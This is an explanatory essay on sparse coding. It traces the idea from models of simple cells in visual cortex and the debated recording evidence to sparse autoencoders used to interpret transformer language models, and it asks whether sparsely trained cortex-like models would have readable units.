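# Sparse coding as a built-in training objective: would a cortex-like model learn units with one meaning each?

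## The question and the ideas it rests on

Sparse coding trains a neural network to represent each input with only a few of its many units active. Researchers proposed it in the 1990s to explain the responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In the 2020s, researchers used the same mathematics to build sparse autoencoders, separate networks that they fit to an already trained language model to read its internal activity. The question is whether a brain-like model trained to be sparse from the start would have readable units of its own, making the second network unnecessary.

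"Readable" here means only that a person who studies one unit can say what it stands for, and that the answer holds across the inputs the model meets. Much of the interest in readable models comes from AI safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. They add that tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has a capability but can never verify that it lacks one.

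### Units, layers and objectives

A neural network consists of units, which are neurons in a brain and small calculations in an artificial network. An artificial unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation, and the nearest equivalent for a neuron is its firing rate. Units are arranged in layers. All the units in a layer receive the same input, and their activations form the input to the next layer, so a layer of 512 units outputs a list of 512 numbers.

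Training usually starts from random weights and changes them little by little to lower a single number, the training objective or loss, which measures how badly the network does on its examples. For a language model, the objective measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. A sparse coding objective is the sum of the network's error in rebuilding its input and the amount of activity it uses to do so.

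A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red, or the fact that a passage is in Korean. A feature may be carried by one unit or by a pattern across hundreds of units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe the convenient case of an image classifier in which every neuron fires for a single visual feature, such as a dog's snout. They found some such neurons in the models they had studied, but these seemed rare in large language models. A unit is monosemantic if it stands for one thing and polysemantic if it stands for several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, English dialogue, academic citations and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page).

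That model was a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention modules move information between positions in the text, and blocks of ordinary units then transform the information at each position.

A cortex-like model is a network that learns to predict or rebuild its input through a hierarchy of layers whose design borrows from circuits in the cortex. Designers may use spikes in place of continuous numbers, let neighbouring units inhibit one another, or restrict learning to information that a real synapse could have. SAILnet, the network in Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese's *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011), does all three. It has 1,536 spiking units and looks at 256-pixel patches of photographs, so there are six units per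 pixel. A connection from a pixel to a unit changes according to the activity at its two ends. Inhibition grows between units that tend to fire together, which makes their responses less alike, and each unit adjusts its own threshold to keep its average firing rate near a low target. After training, an average patch triggered only 75 spikes across all the units, and the units responded to patterns with the same range of shapes as those recorded in the visual cortex of macaques. SAILnet has a single layer and only encodes pictures, so it is about the simplest case in which to ask whether the units are readable.

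### Storing 100 objects in ten units

How many units should be active at once is a design choice. The choice matters, for example, in a layer of ten units, each either on or off, that must tell 100 objects apart.

In a local code, each object has its own unit. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, compare this to a computer keyboard, where each key stands for one character. The code is easy to read because a given unit stands only for, say, "teapot". But it needs as many units as there are objects, so representing a hundred objects takes a hundred units.

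A dense code, at the other extreme, can use any combination of units, with about half of them on for a typical object. Ten units can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and seven are enough to tell the 100 objects apart, since 2⁷ = 128. But unit 7 is now on for about fifty of the objects, so it means very little alone, and identifying an object requires looking at the whole layer.

A sparse code lies in between. With exactly two units on per object, ten units give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 patterns, which is too few. With three on, they give 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120, which is enough.

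| Code | Units on per object | Patterns that 10 units offer | Units needed for 100 objects | Objects that switch on a given unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Sparse | 3 | 120 | 10 | 30 on average |
| Dense | about 5 | 1,024 | 7 | about 50 |

Three active units in ten is not very sparse, but the compromise looks far better at realistic sizes. A layer of 1,000 units with ten active at a time offers more than 10²³ patterns while 99% of its units stay silent. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) lists further advantages over dense codes. A single additional layer can more often learn the right response to each pattern, an associative memory can store more patterns, and the code can represent several items at the same time. However, representing several items at once can create ambiguity. In the ten-unit layer, two objects with no unit in common activate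 six units. Those six units contain twenty different triples, so up to eighteen absent objects also appear to be present. Földiák calls these "ghost" items.

Sparseness alone does not make a code readable. In the example each unit is on for thirty objects, and readability depends on which thirty. If the designer assigns the triples at random, unit 7 might come on for a teapot, a giraffe, a bus and twenty-seven other things with nothing in common. If each unit instead stands for a property, unit 7 might come on for the thirty objects that have a handle. The two codes are equally sparse, so counting active units cannot distinguish them. Földiák draws this contrast and considers what the components stand for much more significant than sparseness itself. In the second code a teapot and a suitcase share a unit because both have handles, and an object new to the network still gets a sensible pattern.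 Foldiak and Endres call this sort of code explicit. They point out that the similarity it captures depends on how the patterns relate to the world, not on the patterns alone. The hope behind sparse training is that it produces an explicit code rather than a random one.

### Few units per input, few inputs per unit

The word "sparse" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. The example can be drawn as a grid with a row for each of the 100 objects, a column for each of the ten units, and a mark wherever an object switches a unit on. Population sparseness means that few units are active for any one input, so each row has few marks. Lifetime sparseness means that each unit is active for few of the inputs it receives, so each column has few marks. For on/off units, the average share of marked cells must be the same per row as per column, because both averages count the same marks. In the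 sparse code, 300 of the 1,000 cells are marked, so both averages are 30%.

Very different codes can have the same average activity. If units 1, 2 and 3 come on for every object and the other seven never do, every row still has three marks, but no unit distinguishes one object from another. If all ten units come on together for thirty objects and stay silent for the other seventy, every column has its thirty marks, but the layer can only separate the thirty objects from the seventy. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units like these to show that a penalty on each unit's activity is not enough to produce a sparse code. A sparse coding objective therefore has a second part, which requires the network to rebuild its input from the code. Both codes above fail this requirement because they don't identify the object.

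Real activations are graded, so there are several ways to measure sparseness. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) use three measures, each running from 0 to 1: the share of units that stay inactive for an input, how concentrated the response to an input is in a few units, and how concentrated a unit's responses are on a few inputs. They consider the first two more relevant to a code's efficiency and note that the third changes with the time span of the measurement. They also warn that people conflate calling one network sparser than another with calling a network sparse, although there is no agreed threshold for sparse activity.

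The columns matter more for readability than for efficiency, because finding out what a unit means requires looking at what switches it on. A short column helps because there is less to explain, but it doesn't show that the unit has one meaning if the few inputs in it are unrelated.

### Adding a dictionary, or training one in

There are two ways to get a sparse description of what a network represents. The usual one starts from a finished network. Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer of attention and one block of 512 neurons, and collected the activations of those neurons on 8 billion data points. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each list of 512 numbers as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a fixed set. The set is called a dictionary, and each pattern is an atom. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms, and they studied one with 4,096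 in detail. Its atoms were much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the transformer still computed with its 512 neurons, and the dictionary described their activations only approximately. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a network is in some fundamental sense composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

The alternative is to include sparseness in the network's own training objective, so that its units are the dictionary. This removes the second network and its errors. In SAILnet, for example, the connections from the pixels to a unit are that unit's atom, and a further layer would receive the same activations that a researcher inspects. Barez and colleagues class such methods as interpretability by design, but distinguish them from concept bottleneck models, whose designers fix a list of human concepts in advance and force the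 network to work through it. Sparseness constrains only the structure of the code. The data determine what the units represent, so somebody still has to work out what each one stands for.

Meaning in a network could lie along any combination of units, not just single ones. Elhage and colleagues argue that it only makes sense to ask whether meaning settles on single units where something in the architecture sets them apart from other directions. In many parts of a network, nothing does. One could rotate the whole list of activations, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with entirely different units. A sparseness penalty breaks this symmetry. If two units have activations 1 and 0, and the penalty is their sum, the penalty is 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both activations about 0.71, which raises the sum to 1.41. The information is the same but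 the penalty is 41% higher, so training favours the version in which only one unit is active. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of asymmetry a minimal condition, since features may still fail to line up with units.

### The argument in six premises

The case for units that are readable by construction needs all six premises below. Each may hold in part, and Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum, so a weak premise may limit how widely the argument applies without defeating it.

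1. "One meaning" is well defined, and a person can read it. "Has a handle" sounds like one thing and "Korean text or an HTTP request" sounds like two, but the argument needs a test that does not rest on how a label sounds. It also needs the meaning to be one that people can grasp. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and on their definition a concept need not have any natural human description.

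2. A sparse objective recovers the real causes of the data. Foldiak and Endres give the reason for thinking so: an image of millions of pixels has relatively few causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions, so a search for descriptions with few parts may arrive at those causes. The premise is that it does arrive there, and not at some other set of parts that is just as economical.

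3. There are enough units, and the rest of the objective does not reward sharing them. A network with more features than units can still represent them all if it gives them overlapping patterns, which is known as superposition. Having units to spare may not be sufficient either. Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models without superposition and gave up on the idea, for reasons that have to do with the objective of predicting text. A cortex-like model that rebuilds its input has a different objective, so it matters which one the designer adds the sparseness to.

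4. The computation does not need units that mix variables. Many neurons in the cortex respond to a particular combination, say of a stimulus and the rule that currently applies to it, a property called mixed selectivity. If such mixing does necessary work, a model whose units each track one variable will be unable to do that work, or will have to do it somewhere less readable.

5. All this survives stacking. The first layer of a cortex-like model receives pixels or sounds, whose causes are fairly well understood. The second receives the first layer's code, the third receives the second's, and in many designs signals also travel back down. Units with one meaning at the bottom of the hierarchy do not guarantee units with one meaning further up.

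6. It also survives scale and competitive performance. A small network that encodes patches of photographs can be perfectly readable and of no practical use. The argument is about models that people would choose to run, which means that the units have to stay readable in a large model that does its job about as well as an ordinary one of similar cost.

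## Sparse coding in primary visual cortex: objective, inference and learning

The second premise, that a search for short descriptions turns up the causes of the data, comes from the study of vision. The psychologist Fred Attneave (1954) and the neuroscientist Horace Barlow (1961) proposed that nervous systems should exploit the statistical dependencies in the signals that reach them. Olshausen calls this the efficient coding hypothesis in the lecture slides *Things we think we know, and things we should know*. Photographs contain many such dependencies. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a short piece of edge is likely to continue on either side. A code that uses these dependencies can describe the same picture with less activity and less repetition between units.

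The psychologist David Field added the conjecture that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any natural image. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field turned this conjecture into a training objective and tested whether it would produce units like the simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). A simple cell is a neuron whose response is roughly a weighted sum of the light in one patch of the visual field, and the pattern of weights is its receptive field. These receptive fields are localised (they cover a small area), oriented (they favour an edge or bar at a particular angle) and bandpass (they favour detail of a particular coarseness).

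Several groups had already tried to get such fields by training networks on photographs. One common method was principal components analysis, which finds orthogonal patterns that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. These patterns spread over the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like receptive fields. The method also produced the same patterns for artificial images that had the overall spectrum of a photograph but scrambled phases, and therefore no edges. This is because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while an edge is an arrangement of many pixels.

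### The energy function

Olshausen and Field assume that an image patch I is a weighted sum of atoms:

I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ

Each atom φᵢ is itself a small picture, the same size as the patch. The atoms stay the same from one patch to the next, and the activations aᵢ change. For a given patch, the model scores a set of activations by its energy. In the convention that is now usual, with a factor of ½ that the 1996 paper leaves out, the energy is

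E = ½ ‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is half the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over pixels. The second term penalizes activity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) as the penalty function S and got similar results with all three. Each function penalizes one active unit less than the same information spread across two.

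There is also a probabilistic reading. Suppose that the world makes a patch by drawing each activation independently from some distribution, summing the atoms, and adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the activations given the patch as

P(a | I) ∝ P(I | a) × P(a)

The negative logarithm of the first factor is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. If the distribution of each activation is proportional to exp(−βS(a)), the negative logarithm of the second factor is β Σᵢ S(aᵢ), plus another constant. Adding the two and multiplying by σ² gives the energy, with λ = βσ². The activations with the lowest energy are therefore the most probable explanation of the patch, given a prior belief that most activations are close to zero. The choice S(a) = |a| corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and S(a)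 = log(1 + a²) to a Cauchy distribution. Because λ increases with σ², noisier images shift the trade-off away from accuracy and toward sparseness.

The assumption that activations are independent is wrong for photographs, because edges line up along contours. Olshausen lists the remaining dependencies among activations as a known feature of the model. The assumption that image components add together is also a simplification, since nearby objects hide distant ones. An atom can at best correspond to a piece of an edge, rather than to the object that produced it.

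### Two loops

Training alternates between a fast process and a slow one. The fast one is inference, which holds the dictionary fixed and finds the activations that minimise E for one patch. Sliding downhill on E gives

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − λS′(aᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the match between atom i and the patch (the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products), Cᵢⱼ is the same measure for atoms i and j, and S′ is the slope of the cost. The process runs until the activations stop changing.

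The slow process is learning. After inference on a batch of patches, each atom moves a little to reduce the error that remains:

Δφᵢ = η × average of aᵢ(I − Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ)

The term in brackets is the residual, the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed. The rule adds a small multiple of the residual to each atom, in proportion to its unit's activity, with η setting the step size. An atom therefore changes only on patches for which its unit is active. Sparseness could plausibly lead to meaning this way, because a unit that is active on a small and coherent set of patches will get an atom that resembles what those patches share. However, the rule doesn't guarantee that the set is coherent.

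Doubling the length of every atom and halving every activation leaves the reconstruction the same but lowers E, so training on E alone would make the atoms grow without limit. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting each atom's length to keep the variance of its activations at a set level.

They first tested the method on artificial images built from known components, which were a few random pixels, a few striped gratings, or a few overlapping Gabor functions (small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges). In all three cases the learned atoms matched the components. They then used ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They filtered these to even out the coarse and fine detail, because coarse variation in brightness would otherwise dominate the squared error. They trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16 pixel patches cut from the photographs,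 starting from random values and updating after every 100 patches. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

Nearly all the atoms were localised, oriented and bandpass. Together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. The average atom responded to a range of scales 1.1 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling) and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. Olshausen and Field give about 1.5 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of about 2 for real simple cells, so the atoms were somewhat short for their width. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images.

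They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a unit's activations are mostly near zero with a few large exceptions. It was 20 with the trained dictionary and 7 with the random one they started from, because inference makes activity sparse whatever the atoms are. Training made the code sparser still and turned the random atoms into ones a person can describe, such as "an edge at this angle, in this place, at this scale".

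This dictionary had fewer atoms (192) than the patch had pixels (256). Olshausen and Field's longer follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrates on overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than the input has dimensions. V1 is thought to be overcomplete, since it has many more neurons than the part of the thalamus that supplies its input. In an overcomplete dictionary, many combinations of atoms can rebuild the same patch, and the penalty on activity determines which one is used. A unit's response is then no longer a simple weighted sum of pixels, because it depends on which other atoms could represent the same image content. Olshausen and Field suggested that this might explain the mild departures from linearity in recordings of simple cells.

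### Competition between units

Each term in the equation for inference has a counterpart in a circuit. The match bᵢ is excitation from the input. The terms Cᵢⱼaⱼ are inhibition from other units, and are strongest between units with similar atoms. The last term pulls activity towards zero. The locally competitive algorithm, which Christopher Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, arranges the same ingredients in a more neuron-like way. Each unit has an internal value uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's voltage, and is active only if that value exceeds a threshold:

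τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼaⱼ

aᵢ = uᵢ − λ if uᵢ is above λ, and 0 otherwise

This version assumes atoms of length 1, nonnegative activations and the cost |a|. The constant τ sets the speed. Olshausen describes a circuit of this kind, with leaky units, excitation from below, local inhibition and thresholds, as a much more efficient implementation than the original equation.

An example with two units and a two-pixel input shows the competition. Let the atoms be φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the input be (1, 0), and λ be 0.1. The first unit's drive is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the second's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The match between the two atoms is also 0.6. Without inhibition, both units would be active, at 0.9 and 0.5.

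With inhibition, both values start to rise, and the second unit briefly crosses its threshold. But the first unit rises faster, and its inhibition pushes the second back down. The first unit settles at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The second now receives 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so it is silent. Since it is silent, it does not inhibit the first unit, and the state is stable. It is also the state with the lowest energy:

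| Activations | Reconstruction | Half the squared error | Cost of activity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 (no inhibition) | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.095 |

The perfect reconstruction comes second because allowing a small error lowers the activity penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. The active unit's value is therefore 0.9, where the true value is 1. This shrinkage is a constant side effect of the penalty |a|.

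When the input is exactly the first atom, the second unit stays inactive even if the two atoms are similar. If the match between them is g, the second unit's net input is g − g(1 − λ) = gλ, which is below λ for any g less than 1. A unit whose atom is present in the input stays active despite the competition. If the input is the sum of the two atoms, (1.6, 0.8), each unit's drive is 1.6 and both settle at about 0.94.

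A plain filter with the weights (0.6, 0.8) would respond to the input (1, 0) at 60% of full strength, and someone studying it would conclude that it responds to several things. In the competitive circuit, the same unit is silent for that input, so it responds more selectively than its atom suggests. Olshausen and Field saw this effect when they mapped their network's receptive fields by showing it one spot at a time. The fields closely resembled the atoms, and they attributed the main difference to the extra selectivity that sparsifying produces. The atom shows what a unit contributes to the reconstruction, but predicting when the unit will be active also requires knowing its competitors.

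### Learning with local information

In the example, the strength of inhibition between two units equals the match between their atoms. A synapse cannot calculate this match because the calculation requires every weight of both units. Péter Földiák's 1990 model avoids this problem by learning the inhibition from activity. As *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network* (2018) describes it, each unit receives input from the senses and inhibition from every other unit. The connections from the senses follow Hebb's rule and strengthen when both ends are active together. The connections between units are "anti-Hebbian", which means that inhibition grows between units that are active together too often, as in SAILnet. Two units with similar atoms come to inhibit each other strongly because they would otherwise respond to the same inputs.

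Real neurons generally either excite or inhibit their targets, whereas Földiák's units do both. *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network* assigns the two roles to separate neurons. In its simulations, relatively few inhibitory neurons can remove most of the correlation between the excitatory ones.

SAILnet, the spiking network from 2011, builds on Földiák's rules. Let nᵢ be the number of spikes from unit i in response to a patch, Xₖ the brightness of pixel k, Qᵢₖ the weight from that pixel to the unit, Wᵢₘ the inhibition between units i and m, and θᵢ the unit's threshold. After each patch, or each batch of patches, Zylberberg and colleagues change all three kinds of quantity, with α, β and γ setting the speed of learning:

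ΔWᵢₘ = α(nᵢnₘ − p²)

ΔQᵢₖ = βnᵢ(Xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ)

Δθᵢ = γ(nᵢ − p)

The target p is 0.05 spikes per patch. If two units fired independently at that rate, the product of their spike counts would average p², so the first rule adds inhibition only when they fire together more often than chance. The second rule is a version of Hebb's rule that keeps the weights from growing without limit. The third rule adjusts each unit's threshold to keep its average rate near p.

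The second rule differs from Olshausen and Field's only in what it subtracts from the pixel Xₖ. Their rule subtracts the whole reconstruction, leaving the residual Xₖ − Σⱼ nⱼQⱼₖ, while SAILnet's subtracts only the unit's own contribution, nᵢQᵢₖ. Olshausen and Field wrote that their rule has a local implementation, but Zylberberg and colleagues call it non-local because a synapse would need the activity and weights of every other unit. Whether it is local depends on the assumed circuit, because a synapse could use each pixel's residual only if a separate set of neurons carried it.

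Zylberberg and colleagues prove that their simpler rule approximates the full one, averaged over many patches, when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated. This works because when one unit fires, few others do, and their contributions to the reconstruction tend to cancel out over time. Sparseness therefore also makes the local learning rule accurate in this network.

SAILnet's units share three kinds of shape with macaque neurons: small blobs with no orientation, striped patches and long edge detectors. The 1996 algorithm matched the recorded cells less well. The first comparison relied on fitting Gabor functions, which worked for only 116 of the 250 macaque cells. Zylberberg and DeWeese later compared shapes without assuming a formula and found good agreement with the same 250 cells.

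### Tests against recordings

A designer can train a model on this objective whether or not the cortex follows it, but the recordings show how far such a model can be called cortex-like.

Matching receptive field shapes is fairly weak evidence, because other objectives might produce the same shapes. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that several related algorithms seemed able to reach similar results. A harder test is to change what an animal sees as it grows up, change the model's training images to match, and check whether both develop in the same way. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, collected experiments on cats reared in six abnormal conditions, such as seeing only stripes of one orientation, having one eye covered, or having misaligned eyes. They filtered their training images to imitate each condition and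 trained three different sparse models. In the stripe condition, both the cats and the models developed too many fields with the orientation they had seen. All three models reproduced the main changes in every condition. One of them was k-means clustering, which works quite differently from Olshausen and Field's model, so the results support sparseness in general more than any one energy function. Hunt and colleagues claim to predict where development ends up, but not necessarily its course.

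The other kind of test measures activity directly. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), Vinje and Gallant reported on 61 neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys watched movies that imitated what falls on the retina as the gaze moves across a photograph. Average lifetime sparseness, on a scale where 100% means a neuron responded to a single frame, was 41% when the movie covered only the neuron's receptive field and 62% when the movie was four times as wide. The wider movie also made the responses of different neurons less alike.

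A competitive circuit should behave this way, because a larger picture activates more of a neuron's neighbours, which inhibit it. Suppression outweighed excitation in these recordings by about 4.5 to 1 among the frames where the surroundings had a significant effect. However, Vinje and Gallant found no significant difference in sparseness between natural movies and sequences of random gratings in the 22 neurons they tested with both, so the effect was not specific to natural scenes. The absolute values also depend on how responses are counted, since averaging them within each fixation of the gaze lowered the 62% figure to 45%.

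Vinje and Gallant compared neurons from separate recording sessions, so they could only estimate how many are active at once. Imaging methods that follow hundreds of neurons together can measure this. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used one in awake monkeys and found very sparse activity. They present this as the first direct measure of population sparseness, but it covers only the upper layers of V1. In *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) recorded many cells at once across the layers of cat V1 and found that a sparse coding model matched the spread of their responses.

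*Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* describes sparsening as established in monkeys and cats but debatable in ferrets, and finds no strong evidence for it in rodents. It adds that the effect may be limited to excitatory cells, since inhibitory cells have shown the opposite. Evidence in mice came later, in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*. Yoshida and Ohki (2020) recorded several hundred V1 neurons at a time and reconstructed the images from a weighted sum of their activity. A small number of highly responsive neurons was enough for each image, and including the rest made the reconstruction worse. This is close to the 1996 model's assumption that a few active units add up to the image.

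These studies show that V1 activity is sparse in some sense, but not that the cortex optimises for sparseness. Selective neurons will be quiet most of the time whatever the reason for their selectivity, and we have no reference value for how sparse an optimised code should be. Berkes, White and Fiser made this objection in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), and considered how sparseness should change rather than its absolute level. If the cortex learns to be sparse, activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. If inhibition between neurons maintains the sparseness, disrupting that inhibition should make activity less sparse.

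For the first prediction, they trained a sparse coding model with 48 units and confirmed that its sparseness rose during learning. They then recorded neural activity in 15 ferrets watching scenes from a movie. The ferrets ranged in age from 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. All three measures of sparseness fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. The neurons' activity also became more interdependent.

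Berkes and colleagues tested the second prediction with anaesthesia. In the two-unit example, halving the inhibition makes the second unit active, and the activations settle at about 0.82 and 0.25. Similarly, weakening the connections between units in their larger model lowered every measure of sparseness. Light anaesthesia with isoflurane is thought to leave the input to V1 mostly intact while disrupting signals within the cortex and from higher areas, so it should also make activity less sparse. Instead, in three rats with 39 recorded units in total, activity became sparser as the anaesthesia deepened.

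Zylberberg and DeWeese answered the first result in 2013 by showing that sparse coding models can also become less sparse as they learn. They started a SAILnet of 250 units with high thresholds and strong inhibition, which made its activity sparser than the learning rules would eventually make it. As it learned, all three measures of sparseness fell, and the receptive fields still came to resemble those of macaques. An otherwise identical network with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition started out less sparse, became sparser, and ended at about the same level as the first.

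They got the same two outcomes from Olshausen and Field's program by changing only the size of the initial atoms. Rebuilding a patch from small atoms takes large activations, which the objective penalizes, so many units stay off at first. As the atoms grow, more units become active and sparseness falls. The prediction that Berkes and colleagues tested therefore follows from sparse coding only with an added assumption about the size of the initial atoms.

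The reply removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to test. If sparseness can either rise or fall as a sparse coding model learns, the trend in the ferrets is no evidence for or against the theory until someone measures how strong thresholds and inhibition are in the newborn cortex. The neurons also become more dependent on each other, which is hard to reconcile with a learning rule that removes correlations, although a network that began with too much inhibition might show this for a while.

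In *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex*, Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) combined a model with recordings from mice and argue that activity becomes sparser over development. This doesn't settle the matter, because they studied spontaneous activity before the eyes open, while Berkes and colleagues measured responses to movies after eye opening.

The simulations of 2013 concern learning, so the results in anaesthetised rats need a separate explanation. One possible explanation is that anaesthesia distorted the measurements by lowering background firing, since two of the three measures rise when every neuron loses the same amount of activity. But the third measure is unaffected by such a loss, and it rose too. Another is that signals from higher areas do something in the awake cortex that a single layer of competing units leaves out. Ito, Joana and colleagues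 (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, compared the responses of 217 neurons in two awake macaques when a picture first appeared and when the monkeys then moved their eyes around it. Of these neurons, 53% responded reliably to the appearance of a picture and 86% to the start of a fixation. Individual neurons in the upper layers also became significantly more selective during free viewing, while those in the middle and lower layers showed no significant change. Ito and colleagues attribute the differences to predictions from higher areas, which neither SAILnet nor the 1996 model includes.

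## How sparse coding became a tool for reading transformers

Sparse coding spread beyond neuroscience long before anyone settled whether the cortex uses it. The method describes a signal as a sum of a few patterns from a fixed set, which is useful for compressing pictures, removing noise or studying the meanings of words, whatever neurons do. Over about thirty years it passed from models of vision to engineering, then to research on language, and finally to transformers.

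### From image patches to word senses

Engineers call the problem dictionary learning, and they developed their own algorithms for both of its loops. Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, performs inference. It picks the atom that best matches the signal, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has picked a set number of atoms. K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, also learns the atoms. It alternates between finding a sparse code for every example and revising the atoms one at a time, fitting each to the examples whose codes include it. Both algorithms usually limit the number of active atoms directly, whereas Olshausen and Field penalized activity.

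Machine learning researchers looked for a faster way to infer sparse codes than running a search for each new input. An autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input after passing it through an intermediate layer, computes its code in one pass. Andrew Ng described a sparse version in lecture notes in 2011. In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the k largest activations in the intermediate layer and sets the rest to zero.

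Researchers first applied sparse coding to language through word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which a program learns from the words that tend to occur nearby. People can rarely interpret a single number, or dimension, in the list. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, review attempts to replace these lists with sparse codes. Two of the attempts were tested by asking people to spot the odd word out among words that shared a dimension. Brian Murphy and colleagues (2012) raised precision on this task from 46% to 92%, and Manaal Faruqui and colleagues (2015) raised accuracy from 57% to 71%.

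Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, gave a reason why this should work. The word "tie" has one embedding but several senses, including a piece of clothing and a drawn match. In their mathematical model of text, an ambiguous word's embedding is approximately the average of the embeddings its senses would have as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If "tie" meant clothing 60% of the time and a drawn match 40%, its embedding would be about 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the match vector. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into invented words and trained new embeddings. With the GloVe embedding method and up to 1,000 pairs, the predicted and trained embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

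Recovering the senses from the embedding is harder, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a weighted sum of others. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all the words share one dictionary, so that the clothing sense of "tie" would use the same atom as "shoe" and "jacket". They ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional embeddings, using about 2,000 atoms and allowing at most five per word. The five for "tie" corresponded to clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singer atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues report that such mistakes are common in a word's last atom or two.

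A word has the same embedding in every sentence, whereas a transformer computes a new vector for it in each context and at each layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues applied sparse coding to these vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). Olshausen was one of the four authors, 25 years after his paper with Field. They used BERT, a 12-layer transformer from Google whose vectors have 768 numbers, and learned a single dictionary for all its layers. Because each layer adds its output to what it receives, they expected atoms from lower layers to persist in higher ones. An iterative algorithm found the activations, as in the original model of V1.

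One of their atoms shows a word's meaning becoming clearer from layer to layer. At the input, the atom was active for "left" in any sense. By layer 4, its strongest activations were all for the verb, as in "he left the building". Its activation at that layer alone separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5% (F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms). A version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech scored 96.3%.

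### The sparse autoencoder

Interest grew after Elhage and colleagues published their work on superposition in 2022. If a transformer holds more features than it has units, those features are the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary, and dictionary learning might find them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this idea at Conjecture, an AI company, using artificial activations made from known features. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reports that a single-layer autoencoder with a penalty on activity recovered those features, although some people had expected such a simple method to fail.

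Two groups then applied the method to real language models in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), including Sharkey, did so in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The other group, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, describes its approach as similar to Sharkey's.

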